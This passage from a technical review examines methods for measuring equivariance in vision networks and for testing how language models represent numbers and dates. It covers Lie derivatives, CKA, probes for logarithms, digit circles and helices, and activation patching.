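| Convolutional autoencoder | simple shapes | 0.993 | 0.176 | 0.99 |
| Multilayer perceptron | simple shapes | 0.998 | 0.668 | 0.99 |
| Vision transformer | simple shapes | 0.981 | 0.950 | 0.62 |
| ZooBot | galaxies | 0.942 | 0.908 | 0.37 |
| DinoBloom | blood cells | 0.883 | 0.777 | 0.48 |

Erdogan and Lucic conclude that a linear transformation explains most of the variation. The evidence supports this well for the two small networks, which they trained on simple shapes. In the three large pretrained networks, the embedding hardly changes under rotation, which accounts for much of the R². For galaxies, the matrix's error is only about a third lower than the error from predicting no change.

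The assumption was still useful. Classifiers were more accurate with the new autoencoders' features than with those of other sparse autoencoders on images of simple shapes, galaxies and blood cells, even where the new autoencoders reconstructed the embeddings less accurately. The advantage was larger for embeddings from the convolutional autoencoder, which change a lot under rotation, than for those from the vision transformer.

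### The Lie derivative

Fitting a map takes many pairs, and the result depends on the estimator. One alternative is to specify the expected map in advance and measure how far the network departs from it. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, do this for very small transformations. They transform the input by a small amount t, undo the expected change in the output, and measure how fast the result moves away from the original output. If the expected change is exp(tA), this rate is

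d/dt [exp(−tA) φ(x + t)] at t = 0, which equals φ′(x) − Aφ(x).

A linear action with generator A satisfies φ′(x) = Aφ(x), and the Lie derivative is the difference between the two sides. If it is zero everywhere, the rule holds for shifts of every size. If it is small but nonzero, the rule may still fail for a large rotation because the errors can add up. The reported score is the average squared length of the derivative divided by the number of output coordinates.

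Gruver and colleagues assume a form for A instead of fitting it. If a layer's output is a grid of positions, they assume that the grid turns with the image. Otherwise, they assume that the output stays the same, so the score for a classifier's final output measures invariance.

A network's error is the sum of one contribution from each layer, magnified or reduced by the layers after it. Gruver and colleagues used this to trace the error to aliasing, which occurs when a grid is too coarse for the detail it has to represent. Suppose a pattern has six cycles across an image and a layer samples it at eight evenly spaced points. The samples are the same as those of a two-cycle pattern that runs the other way. If the image moves slightly to the right, the sampled pattern moves three times as far to the left, so the features don't move with the image.

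In convolutional networks, much of the equivariance error came from layers that reduce the size of the grid and from non-linear functions, which create fine detail. In vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, the step that turns patches into vectors contributed the most error. Shifting images only by whole pixels would have missed important sources of this error. Across hundreds of pretrained models, larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant, and trained transformers could be more equivariant than convolutional networks.

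### Correlating positions before and after

*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) measures equivariance without requiring the map to be specified. It arranges a layer's output as a table with one row for each grid position and one column for each combination of image and channel. It makes a second table from the transformed images, keeps the directions that explain 99% of the variance in each table, and computes the canonical correlations between the two. The equivariance score is the mean correlation, which is high if weighted sums of positions before the transformation can predict weighted sums of positions after it. A separate invariance score also requires the weights to be the same before and after.

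The scores were checked by transforming a layer's output directly, so the correct answer was known. Leaving the output unchanged gave scores near 1. Rotating, moving or rescaling it kept the equivariance score above 0.85 but sharply lowered the invariance score. Random data scored close to zero on both.

In ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the equivariance score was about 0.95 in early layers and fell with depth, while the invariance score rose from 0.11 to 0.34. Both scores settled within the first ten passes through the training data. The fall in equivariance is consistent with results from AlexNet, where maps at later layers were less able to undo a flip. In the deepest layers, training on transformed images raised equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from 0.28 to 0.41.

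In early layers, a vision transformer scored lower on equivariance than ResNet-101, a convolutional network. The transformer's score started at 0.44, rose to about 0.59 and ended at 0.47, while ResNet-101's fell from 0.94 to 0.51. These scores are compatible with Gruver and colleagues' result for transformers because the two studies measured different things. Gruver and colleagues compared how whole models respond to tiny transformations, whereas Lin and colleagues measured how well the positions inside a layer predict each other after rotations of up to 15 degrees combined with small shifts and changes of size.

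### Shared information and shared geometry

*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) proposes two tests that neither specify nor fit a map. The first uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If an embedding is equivariant, the embedding of an image determines the embedding of its rotated copy, and vice versa because the rotation has an inverse. Their mutual information, scaled from 0 to 1, must then be 1. A lower value rules out equivariance, but a value of 1 doesn't prove it.

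One study computed the score exactly for all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 × 4 pixels, after applying a filter and reducing its output to a few possible values. A Laplacian filter compares each pixel with its neighbours on every side, so its output turns with the image, and it scored 1 for every quarter turn. A Sobel filter responds only to contrast between left and right. It scored 0.195 for turns of 90 and 270 degrees but 1 for a half turn, which only reverses the sign of its output. A test that checked whether the output turns with the image would have given a large error for the half turn.

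Schlesinger and colleagues use centred kernel alignment (CKA) for embeddings with thousands of continuous coordinates, where mutual information is impractical. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between two tables of dot products, one for all pairs of centred embeddings of the original images and one for the same pairs after the images are transformed. An orthogonal map between the two sets of embeddings leaves every dot product unchanged, so CKA is 1.

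Conversely, if the tables for the sampled images are proportional, an orthogonal matrix and a change of scale map one set of centred embeddings exactly onto the other, by the argument that gave the months a shift matrix. A linear CKA of 1 therefore implies that a linear map exists for that one transformation, even though nobody has fitted it. It doesn't show that the maps for different rotations compose correctly or work for new images.

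Schlesinger and colleagues applied CKA to ordinary networks for six tasks, including recognising images, colouring them and predicting fluid flow. Training on rotated inputs made the final layer more equivariant in most tasks, but not in colouring. They suggest that colour depends more on texture than on position.

### An equivariant embedding with squared features

An embedding can be exactly equivariant without having a linear action. Suppose an embedding has the coordinates a, b and (a + b)², and a quarter turn changes (a, b) into (−b, a). The third coordinate becomes (a − b)², which depends only on a and b, so one rule works for every input. But the rule contains the product ab, which is not a weighted sum of the three coordinates. If a and b are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the best affine map predicts the first two coordinates perfectly but predicts only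 the mean of the third. The third has 80% of the total variance, so the overall R² is 0.20.

Schlesinger and colleagues built a larger example by concatenating weighted sums of the Laplacian filter's outputs with the squares of other weighted sums. Such squares also occur in real networks. Mutual information stayed at its maximum, and linear CKA was 0.738, compared with 0.007 for the same construction on the Sobel filter. The affine and orthogonal fits left residuals near 0.7, on a scale where an affine fit to shuffled pairs leaves 1. These residuals were still lower than those for the Sobel filter, but a researcher who saw only the 0.7 would probably conclude that the embedding was not equivariant.

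The paper calls this a failure of calibration, which is fair if the test is meant to detect any consistent rule, but the large residual is correct if the test is meant to detect only rules that are matrices. A researcher can learn more by running both kinds of test. High mutual information with a poor affine fit suggests a non-linear rule. Adding products of coordinates to the inputs and targets of the fit may then make the rule linear, as adding a constant coordinate did for the parabola.

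### Where the tests go wrong

The Lie derivative is misleading when the assumed output rule is wrong. Schlesinger and colleagues tested a version that divides by feature size, on networks that process sets of points in a plane. In both columns, lower values mean greater equivariance.

| Network | Lie derivative error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
| Trained on rotated inputs | 0.3702 | 0.0087 |
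| Trained without rotated inputs | 0.6413 | 0.0425 |
| Untrained | 0.2518 | 0.4601 |

The Lie derivative ranked the exactly equivariant network last because that network's features don't follow the assumed rule. It ranked the untrained network first because that network's output barely depends on its input, so rotating the points has almost no effect. CKA ranked all four networks in the expected order.

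The SEIS score has a different limitation, which is that it allows positions to mix but not channels. In some equivariant networks, rotating the image moves the features and also mixes the channels at each position, so the score falls even though the information is still there. HOG is a simple example of this kind of mixing, since flipping the image moves the cells and also swaps edge directions within each cell.

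CKA depends on lengths and angles, so it falls when a transformation acts through a matrix that stretches the embedding, even if the action is linear. It can also stay high when equivariance gets worse. Schlesinger and colleagues reduced the resolution of an equivariant network's features by dropping grid points, which causes aliasing. The equivariance error, measured with the correct map known from the network's design, rose from 0.134 to 0.217, but CKA stayed at 0.999. This happened because the aliasing changed every feature slightly but left the similarities between images almost intact.

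Mutual information becomes uninformative when nearly every image has its own embedding, because one image is then enough to identify its partner under any pairing. For the unprocessed 4 × 4 images, correctly matched pairs and shuffled pairs both share the maximum 16 bits of information. This problem led Lenc and Vedaldi to ask for a simple map.

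## Tests on numbers and dates in language models

Researchers disagree about how language models encode numbers, partly because they have fitted different rules to different ranges. Zhu, Dai and Sui (*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, 2024) found that a linear readout can recover a number's logarithm. Levy and Geva (*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, 2024) instead found a circle for each digit. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, 2025) could identify almost every number from a mixture of waves. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (*Number Representations in LLMs*, 2025) found a line on which larger numbers lie closer together.

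| Study | What the researchers fitted | Numbers | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | linear readout of log₂ x | 2 to 10 digits | a random tenth of the problems |
| Levy and Geva | linear readouts of a cosine and a sine for each digit | up to 2,000 | 200 random numbers |
| Kadlčík and colleagues | linear readouts matched to waves | 0 to 999 | a random twentieth of the numbers at a time |
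| AlQuabeh and colleagues | spacing along a single direction | groups around powers of ten | nothing reported |

None of the four studies held out a block of values or a step size, and none fitted a transition model. Their results are mainly about readouts and the embedding's shape, so they leave open whether adding 1 acts linearly on the embedding.

### Reading out the logarithm

Zhu and colleagues gave three models, LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, 9,000 addition problems, with 1,000 for each length from 2 to 10 digits. They recorded the embedding at the last digit of each number and fitted a ridge regression to predict the number's base-2 logarithm, because the raw values covered too wide a range. On held-out problems, R² was high at every layer, but fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the true number. Replacing the linear regression with a small neural network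 gave no clear improvement.

A high R² is easy to reach with these numbers. If the numbers are uniformly random within each length, a readout that uses only the number of digits has an R² of 0.99 for the logarithm, even though its predictions are typically off by a factor of 1.8. At the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, numbers of the same length did get similar predictions, but by layer 10 the predictions followed the true values closely. As a control, Zhu and colleagues trained probes to predict an unrelated random number of the same length. These probes had larger errors, so the embeddings contain information about a number's value beyond its length.

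The data was split by problem, so a number in the test set could also appear in training. Because there are only 90 two-digit numbers, nearly all of those in the test set had appeared in training, while almost all the ten-digit numbers were new.

Zhu and colleagues also added the readout's weight vector to Mistral-7B's embeddings at layers 14 to 19, and the model gave a larger answer in 73% of cases. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 changed from 6,455 to 12,515. If the embedding contains the logarithm, adding a fixed vector should multiply the answer by a fixed factor. Zhu and colleagues counted any larger answer as a success, so they did not test whether the factor was fixed.

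Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, fitted readouts that predict log₂ x for numerals in two notations, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². At the best layer of Mistral-7B, a readout fitted to both notations had a held-out R² above 0.998. However, the numbers had 2 to 9 digits before any conversion to scientific notation, so length or exponent alone would give an R² of about 0.99. The median error of about 2.3% is much better evidence than the R² that the readout recovers the value.

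A readout fitted to only one notation transferred poorly to the other. R² was 0.56 from ordinary to scientific notation and 0.34 in the other direction. The joint fit did find a single readout that works for both notations. But many readouts fit one notation well, and fitting on that notation alone does not favor the one that also works on the other.

R² also fell sharply, to 0.51, on numerals from real scientific papers, even though Yuchi and colleagues trained this readout on papers too. Half of its predictions were still within about 19% of the true value, so the low R² must come from large errors on some of the other numerals, a narrower spread of values, or both. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers with different roles in a paper may occupy different subspaces, in which case no single readout could cover them all. They also attribute the 2.3% error on synthetic text to the readouts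 overfitting its fixed prompt format.

### Digits or waves

Levy and Geva started from models' mistakes. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. If the model stored a single approximate value, answers off by 1 or 2 should have been more common. Two numbers that differed in one digit were also about equally hard to compare whether they differed in the hundreds or the units.

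They then fitted a separate probe for each digit. Each probe maps the embedding to two coordinates, which should equal cos(36°t) and sin(36°t) for a digit t. The angle of the point gives the digit. On held-out numbers, the probes recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from the third onwards. Writing the numbers in other bases usually gave an accuracy of 20% or less, although base 5 did better.

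Decoding with a single circle for all 2,000 numbers gave the exact number less than 1% of the time. But neighbouring numbers on the circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so this failure doesn't rule out an approximate representation of the whole value.

High accuracy for each digit doesn't show that the model stores digits separately. Suppose the embedding contains a smooth wave of period 100, whose phase advances by 3.6 degrees with each number. From 40 to 49 the phase advances by 32.4 degrees. Least squares lines up the middle of this arc with the correct position for a tens digit of 4, so all ten numbers lie within 16.2 degrees of that position. The positions for neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, so rounding to the nearest one always gives the right digit. A wave of period 1,000 gives the hundreds digit in the same way.

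The two accounts differ on what happens when the number increases by 1. The wave turns by 3.6 degrees from every starting point, which is a linear action. A true circle for the tens digit turns by 36 degrees when the units digit is 9 and otherwise stays still. No matrix acting on the digit circles can do this, because a matrix adds the contributions of the two circles, so whether one circle turns can't depend on the position of the other. For the tens circle, the best matrix has an R² of 0.966, compared with 0.962 for predicting no change.

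To test whether a model encodes digits separately or represents the whole number as a wave, a researcher could compare the step from 40 to 49 with the step from 49 to 50. If the digits are separate, the embedding should move in the plane that encodes the tens only during the second step. If the number is represented as a wave, the embedding should rotate nine times as far in that plane during the first step as during the second.

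Two experiments that changed embeddings support some form of encoding by digit. Levy and Geva reversed the signs of a digit's two circle coordinates at layer 3 of Llama 3 8B, which should shift that digit by 5, for example turning 375 into 325. The model produced the intended number in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable intervention with a linear probe gave the exact number less than 1% of the time. In Mistral-7B, which uses a token for each digit, Zhu and colleagues replaced the embedding at the last digit of 5678 with the one at the last digit of 9999. A linear readout recovered the whole value 9999 from the new embedding, but the model added as if the number were 5679.

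Kadlčík and colleagues designed a probe that explicitly uses waves to identify a number from its input embedding, the vector that a model assigns to a token before any processing. They used the embeddings for the numbers from 0 to 999. The probe reduces an embedding to 100 coordinates, compares the result with a pattern for each possible number, and chooses the number whose pattern matches best. A fixed set of sines and cosines generates all the patterns, so the probe has a pattern even for numbers that it never saw in training.

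The probe identified unseen numbers almost perfectly in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings. The probe did poorly on the largest OLMo 2 model, whose embeddings had little wave structure, yet that model made errors on only 0.05% of additions.

The same study tested linear readouts of x and of its logarithm, and the wave-based probe was more accurate than both. Kadlčík and colleagues took this as evidence against a linear encoding. But they scored the readouts by whether the prediction rounded to the exact number, and a readout can fail that test even with an almost perfect R². For numbers from 0 to 999, a readout with an R² of 0.999 has a typical error of about 9. If its errors follow a normal distribution, its predictions round to the exact number only about 4% of the time.

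A follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the waves persist in later layers and in ordinary sentences. Wave-based probes identified held-out numbers with more than 90% accuracy in most cases, with the weakest results mainly in the first and last layers. As in Yuchi and colleagues' work, the results depended on the context of the training data. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes fitted to natural sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those fitted to arithmetic prompts failed on natural sentences.

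### How the projection changes the spacing

AlQuabeh and colleagues examined how far apart numbers lie along a line in the models' embeddings. They sampled numbers from groups around powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020, and gave the models prompts that required copying a number. They reduced the embeddings to one dimension with the first principal component and, separately, with partial least squares, which finds the direction along which the embeddings have the greatest covariance with the known values.

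Their index β is the factor by which the gap between neighbouring groups grows. It is 10 if the spacing is linear in the values, 1 if it is linear in their logarithms, and less than 1 if the compression is stronger than logarithmic.

| Model | β, principal component | β, projection trained on the values |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
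| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that only the principal component shows systematic compression. The contrast seems weaker on their own index, β, which is well below 10 in five of the six trained projections. Only Mistral-7B's trained projection is consistent with even spacing, and its β has a standard deviation of 8.28.

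Principal component analysis and a linear readout can give different answers about the same embedding and both be right. If the coordinates are 10 log₁₀ x and x/1,000, for numbers x from 1 to 1,000, the first has a range of 30 and the second a range of about 1. The first principal component then follows the logarithm almost exactly, but a linear readout can still recover x perfectly from the second coordinate. In the real embeddings, the first component held only 31–60% of the variance, so much of the rest could reflect other structure.

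Token length is a further problem, because longer numbers often take more tokens. AlQuabeh and colleagues ran the same analysis on random letter strings with matching token lengths. The strings formed a clear line in Pythia-2.8B but not in LLaMA-2-7B or GPT-2 Large. In Pythia-2.8B, the rank correlation with the expected order was 0.89 for letters and 0.94 for numbers, and β was 0.53 for letters and 0.54 for numbers. Token length could therefore account for much of the apparent number line in that model. The groups also straddle the points where numbers gain a digit, so averaging within a group hides any jump there.

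### A test with 26 numbers

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tried to settle the question with methods from psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical quantities. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference people can notice is proportional to the size of the quantity. A logarithmic scale would produce this pattern because it gives equal ratios equal distances.

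The main experiment used 26 numbers: 1 to 10, 15, the tens from 20 to 90, and 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. Cacioli placed each number in five sentences, averaged its embeddings and measured the distance between the averages for all 325 pairs of numbers. He then predicted these distances from the difference between the two numbers, from the difference between their logarithms, and from a power law that can fall between the linear and logarithmic predictions.

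At the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct where the pattern was clearest, the logarithmic prediction had an R² of 0.83–0.88 and the linear one 0.14–0.32. The logarithmic prediction also fit better at all 16 later layers in both Llama and Mistral-7B-Instruct, for numbers, durations and lengths. It fit better than the linear one in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct too, which Cacioli added after registering the analysis plan, but the fit was weaker than in the other two models.

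These scores are evidence against even spacing on a straight line, but they do not directly test for a linear action. Numbers on a circle or a helix would also fail the linear distance test, even though a matrix can add 1 on both. If distances depended exactly on the ratio of two numbers, a single rigid map would represent multiplication by a fixed factor. Cacioli did not fit such a map or hold out numbers when fitting the distances. He also notes that other smooth forms of compression would give similar rank correlations.

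The choice of numbers made some structures hard to detect. Of the 17 numbers above 9, 16 are multiples of 10 (the exception is 15), so a circle for the units digit would put those 16 at the same point. Cacioli planned to look for waves only if the distance models fitted poorly, and they never did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence against waves or digit circles.

Cacioli also fitted a linear readout of the logarithm and got an R² of 1.0 at every layer, as expected with only 26 numbers and 4,096 coordinates. Cacioli acknowledges that this score can't identify a good layer or determine a unique direction. As a check, he required the first principal component of the 26 averages to have a correlation above 0.80 with the logarithm.

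Cacioli then added the readout's direction to the embeddings while the models compared quantities. With ordinary numerals, the models were almost always right, which left little room for the intervention to change their answers. So he repeated the intervention with expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight".

In Llama, the direction changed the probability of an answer 4.1 times as much as random directions did at layer 5, but only 1.2 times as much at layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest. Even at layer 5, the average change was only 2.8 percentage points. The ratios differed less in Mistral (2.9 at layer 13 and 2.3 at layer 22), but the absolute effect was again much smaller in the later layer.

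One explanation is that the later layers contain the logarithmic pattern but don't use it for the comparison. Another is that the intervention used the wrong direction, since many directions fit 26 points exactly. The intervention may also have come too late in the network. In Mistral-7B, Zhu and colleagues found that replacing the embeddings of a number's tokens strongly affected the answer before layer 14 but had little effect after layer 20, when the last token of the prompt mattered instead.

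### Can local linearity settle the dispute?

To reconcile the linear and logarithmic results, Cacioli proposes that the embedding is logarithmic over a wide range but close enough to linear over short ranges for linear probes to work. How well this explanation works depends on the range. The table gives the R² of the best linear prediction of x from log x.

| Range | R² |
|---|---|
| 100 to 110 | 0.9998 |
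| 100 to 999 | 0.93 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.76 |
| 2 to 10 digits, equally many of each length | 0.30 |

Local linearity could explain good readouts of x among three-digit numbers, but not the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose numbers correspond to the last row. Cacioli describes their probes as favouring a linear target, but the target was log₂ x. A linear readout of the logarithm is what we would expect from a logarithmic line, so the two results don't conflict.

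The more serious problem is that digit count rises in steps as the logarithm increases. Across Cacioli's 26 numbers, digit count explains 86% of the logarithm's variance. To separate the two, he compared how much of the variation in distances each explained on its own. The logarithm explained 55–63% and digit count 8–15%. The pattern also changed little when he used only single-token numbers. Digit or token length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

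*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that number embeddings warp where numbers gain a digit. Pairs of numbers on opposite sides of such a boundary produced larger decision signals than equally distant pairs on the same side. The jump at 100 that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J is an example of the same effect.

A cleaner test would use only three-digit numbers with the same number of tokens. On a logarithmic line, the step from 100 to 101 is about nine times as long as the step from 900 to 901. If the compression came only from digit count, the two steps would be equally long. Comparing many steps at each end of the range would average out the effects of individual digits.

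### Fitting a map that adds 1

*Beyond the Readout* (2026) comes closest to testing a transition model for numbers. It identifies a 22-dimensional part of the embedding that affects a model's numerical answers. It then fits an orthogonal map from each number's embedding to the next number's, using only addition problems in text, and tests the map on numbers left out of the fit. It also tests the map on three other combinations of input type and arithmetic operation, after aligning their coordinates.

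The map also worked under these other conditions. When the researchers applied it inside the model, every part of the correct next number was among the model's top five candidates 88.7% of the time, compared with 75.8% without the map. In this test, the model saw the earlier parts of the correct answer before predicting each part. When it had to write the whole answer itself, it was right only 9.5% of the time. *Beyond the Readout* treats the map as a local regularity and doesn't claim that the model does arithmetic by applying it repeatedly.

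No study appears to have run the full composition test on numbers. The competing accounts predict different results:

- With smooth waves, or the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted, one matrix adds 1 everywhere and its powers predict large shifts.
- With a logarithmic line, a map fitted to small numbers overshoots on large ones.
- With separate digit circles, the errors concentrate where a digit carries over, as from 39 to 40.

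An embedding may combine all three structures, so the test should give a score for each group of directions as well as for the whole embedding.

### Years across languages and formats

Dates also vary by language and format. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the years from 1990 to 2024 in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. They wrote dates in three formats, including 2023-07-03 and 03/07/2023, and averaged each year's embeddings over several contexts. They then subtracted each year's average from the next, giving a path of 34 steps for each language.

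In Qwen 3, plots of the path's main components showed irregular paths at the input and nearly straight ones by layer 21 for English, German and Chinese. For Hausa, the years formed a curved cluster. Two of the formats write dates identically in English and Hausa, so any difference in those formats must come from the surrounding text.

A nearly straight path with equal steps would mean that one year has a constant offset. Bhatia and colleagues calculate the average step and treat a stable average as a clear direction forward in time. But the intermediate years cancel in this average:

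(1/34) Σ [φ(y + 1) − φ(y)] = [φ(2024) − φ(1990)] / 34.

It therefore depends only on the first and last years. Testing for a constant offset requires comparing the individual steps with each other, or predicting steps left out of the fit.

Their main score, which they call temporal linearity, was the R² of a linear readout of the year, month or day. Across models, its correlation with accuracy on questions about time was 0.77 in English, 0.75 in Chinese, 0.44 in German, 0.34 in Arabic and 0.10 in Hausa. Within each language, the readout of the year was usually more closely related to accuracy than those of the month and day.

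Tokenization mattered more in Arabic and Hausa. Bhatia and colleagues scored how badly each tokenizer breaks up a date, for example by splitting the Hausa month "Oktoba" into three pieces. In date arithmetic, this score correlated with accuracy at −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. In a regression on 285,000 answers, broken-up dates were the stronger predictor of errors in Arabic and Hausa, while temporal linearity was the stronger predictor of correct answers in the other three languages. These are correlations, and the study included only two languages with less training data.

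The readout scores are weak evidence for a straight path. The study describes no held-out years, and with only a few dozen averages, an unpenalised readout would normally fit exactly. The range is also short. If a century formed a full circle in the embedding, 1990 to 2024 would cover 122 degrees, and a linear readout from that arc would still have an R² of 0.997. The digits could also produce some of the regularity, since the range contains only one change of century and the last two digits increase on either side of it.

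Gurnee and Tegmark ran a stricter test by holding out decades and centuries, although it concerned the dates of people and works, not years written in the text. For months and days, Štefánik and colleagues held out one value at a time and used a probe that fits the frequency, size and starting point of each wave. In all six models, the best version of this probe identified 11 of the 12 held-out months and 6 of the 7 held-out days.

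The probe always missed the first item in the list, January or Monday. When the researchers reversed the list, it missed December or Sunday instead, so the error probably comes from how the probe handles position zero. The months it identified are evidence that a rule fitted to eleven months can locate the twelfth. But every month has a neighbour on both sides, so this is interpolation. The probe also reads out only a month's position and doesn't predict how the embedding changes from one month to the next.

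## Whether the model uses the structure

A transition model can predict embeddings well even if the rest of the network doesn't use what it predicts. Suppose an embedding has three coordinates. The first two place a number on a circle, the third holds its size, and the next layer multiplies them by the weights 0, 0 and 1. A rotation matrix predicts the first two coordinates perfectly, but rotating them doesn't change the output because their weights are 0.

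Such unused structure can come from the data, since word statistics alone can arrange the months in a circle. It can also come from the input and the architecture, which is why an untrained network is a useful baseline. In *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), probes for one property of geometric constraints scored 0.718 to 0.739 out of 1 on eight pretrained language models and 0.676 to 0.690 on networks with random weights.

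*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches between what probes could recover and what affected the answer in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count.

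### Replacing an embedding with its prediction

To test whether later layers depend on a structure, researchers change the embedding and let the network finish its computation. This method, activation patching, replaces an internal vector in one run with a vector from elsewhere. For a transition model, the replacement is the predicted embedding. Take the prompt "23 + 45 =", which a language model answers with 68, and a shift of 4 in the first number:

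1. Run the prompt and record φ(23), the embedding at the token for 23.
2. Calculate M(4)φ(23), the predicted embedding of 27.
3. Run the prompt again with this prediction in place of φ(23).
4. Check whether the answer moves from 68 to 72.

Counting changed answers hides partial effects, so researchers often compare logits, the scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. Let z be the logit of 72 minus the logit of 68. The share of the true effect that the prediction recovers is

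recovery = (z with M(4)φ(23) − z unpatched) / (z with φ(27) − z unpatched),

where φ(27) comes from running "27 + 45 =". A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the same effect as the true embedding.

| Replacement | What it measures |
|---|---|
| True embedding at x + δ | how much this layer and token matter |
| φ(x) plus a random vector as long as the predicted change | the effect of any disturbance of that size |
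| Leading principal components of the true embedding | whether the rule does better than keeping the directions of greatest variance |
| Prediction for a different shift | whether the output follows the size of the shift |

The random vector is a weak control. In 4,096 dimensions, its typical component along any one direction is only 1/64 of its length, so it hardly moves the embedding along the few directions that a later layer may use. A displacement for another variable in the same text is a stronger control.

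The true embedding can have a small effect if the network has already copied x to other tokens. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives an example with two film reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. Replacing the vector at either word in an early layer moved the model's answer about half as far as replacing the whole layer. Low recovery therefore counts against the rule only if the true embedding has a clear effect at the same place.

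### A helix for addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested a parametric curve this way. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums a + b with both numbers from 0 to 99, and the models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly. At each layer they modelled the embedding at the token for a as C·B(a), where B(a) contains

a, cos 180°a, sin 180°a, cos 72°a, sin 72°a, cos 36°a, sin 36°a, cos 3.6°a, sin 3.6°a.

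The curve, called a generalised helix, combines a line with four waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Its coefficients, C, were found by linear regression.

For each test, they used two prompts that differed only in the first number, such as 27 + 45 and 61 + 45. They ran the second prompt, replaced the embedding of 61 with the helix's point for 27, and measured how much the logit of 72 rose. The scores below are averages over 100 pairs at the best layer of GPT-J. "Components" means the first nine principal components of the true embedding, "circles" means the four waves without the line, and "polynomial" means a curve of degree nine.

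| Task | True embedding | Helix | Circles | Components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| solving x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

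For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the true embedding's effect, and the principal components recovered 73%. Dropping the line from the helix lowered the score only from 7.21 to 6.83, so most of the helix's effect came from the waves. But the principal components beat the helix on division, multiplication and solving for x, so the helix must leave out something in the embedding that is useful for those tasks.

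Two controls make overfitting an unlikely explanation. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix on 80% of the values of a and patched with the other 20%, it still outperformed the principal components. The withheld values also came from the range 0 to 99, so this control mainly tests interpolation. In the second control, a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no relevant effect. In another experiment, removing the helix's directions from the embedding harmed addition about as much as removing the whole embedding.

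GPT-J's ordinary mistakes, made without any intervention, fit the same account. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Numbers ten apart have the same position on every wave except the slowest, so a network that relies on the waves should confuse them.

The study also shows that a high R² can be weak evidence of how a model computes. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's embeddings of 0 to 99 and got an R² of 0.997. They then added numbers by adding their positions on the line. For sums up to 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. An R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6 on this range, which is too large for exact addition.

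### What adding k does to the helix

Adding k to a moves the linear part forward by k and rotates each wave by k times its angle per step. The table lists these rotations with complete turns removed.

| Added to a | Line | Period 100 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 3.6° | 36° | 72° | 180° |
| 5 | +5 | 18° | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| 10 | +10 | 36° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
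| 50 | +50 | 180° | 0° | 0° | 0° |

With a constant coordinate for the line, one matrix does all this from any starting number, so the helix implies a linear action. The predicted embedding is

φ(a + k) ≈ φ(a) + C[B(a + k) − B(a)],

which keeps whatever part of φ(a) the helix does not describe. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead replaced the whole embedding with a point on the curve. Their experiment tests the curve from which the matrices follow, but not whether a matrix works on a real embedding that lies slightly off the curve.

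It also doesn't show that GPT-J applies such a matrix. For a fixed b, adding b is linear in the embedding of a. But the network has to handle every b, and the rotation then involves products of the two embeddings' coordinates, as in

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

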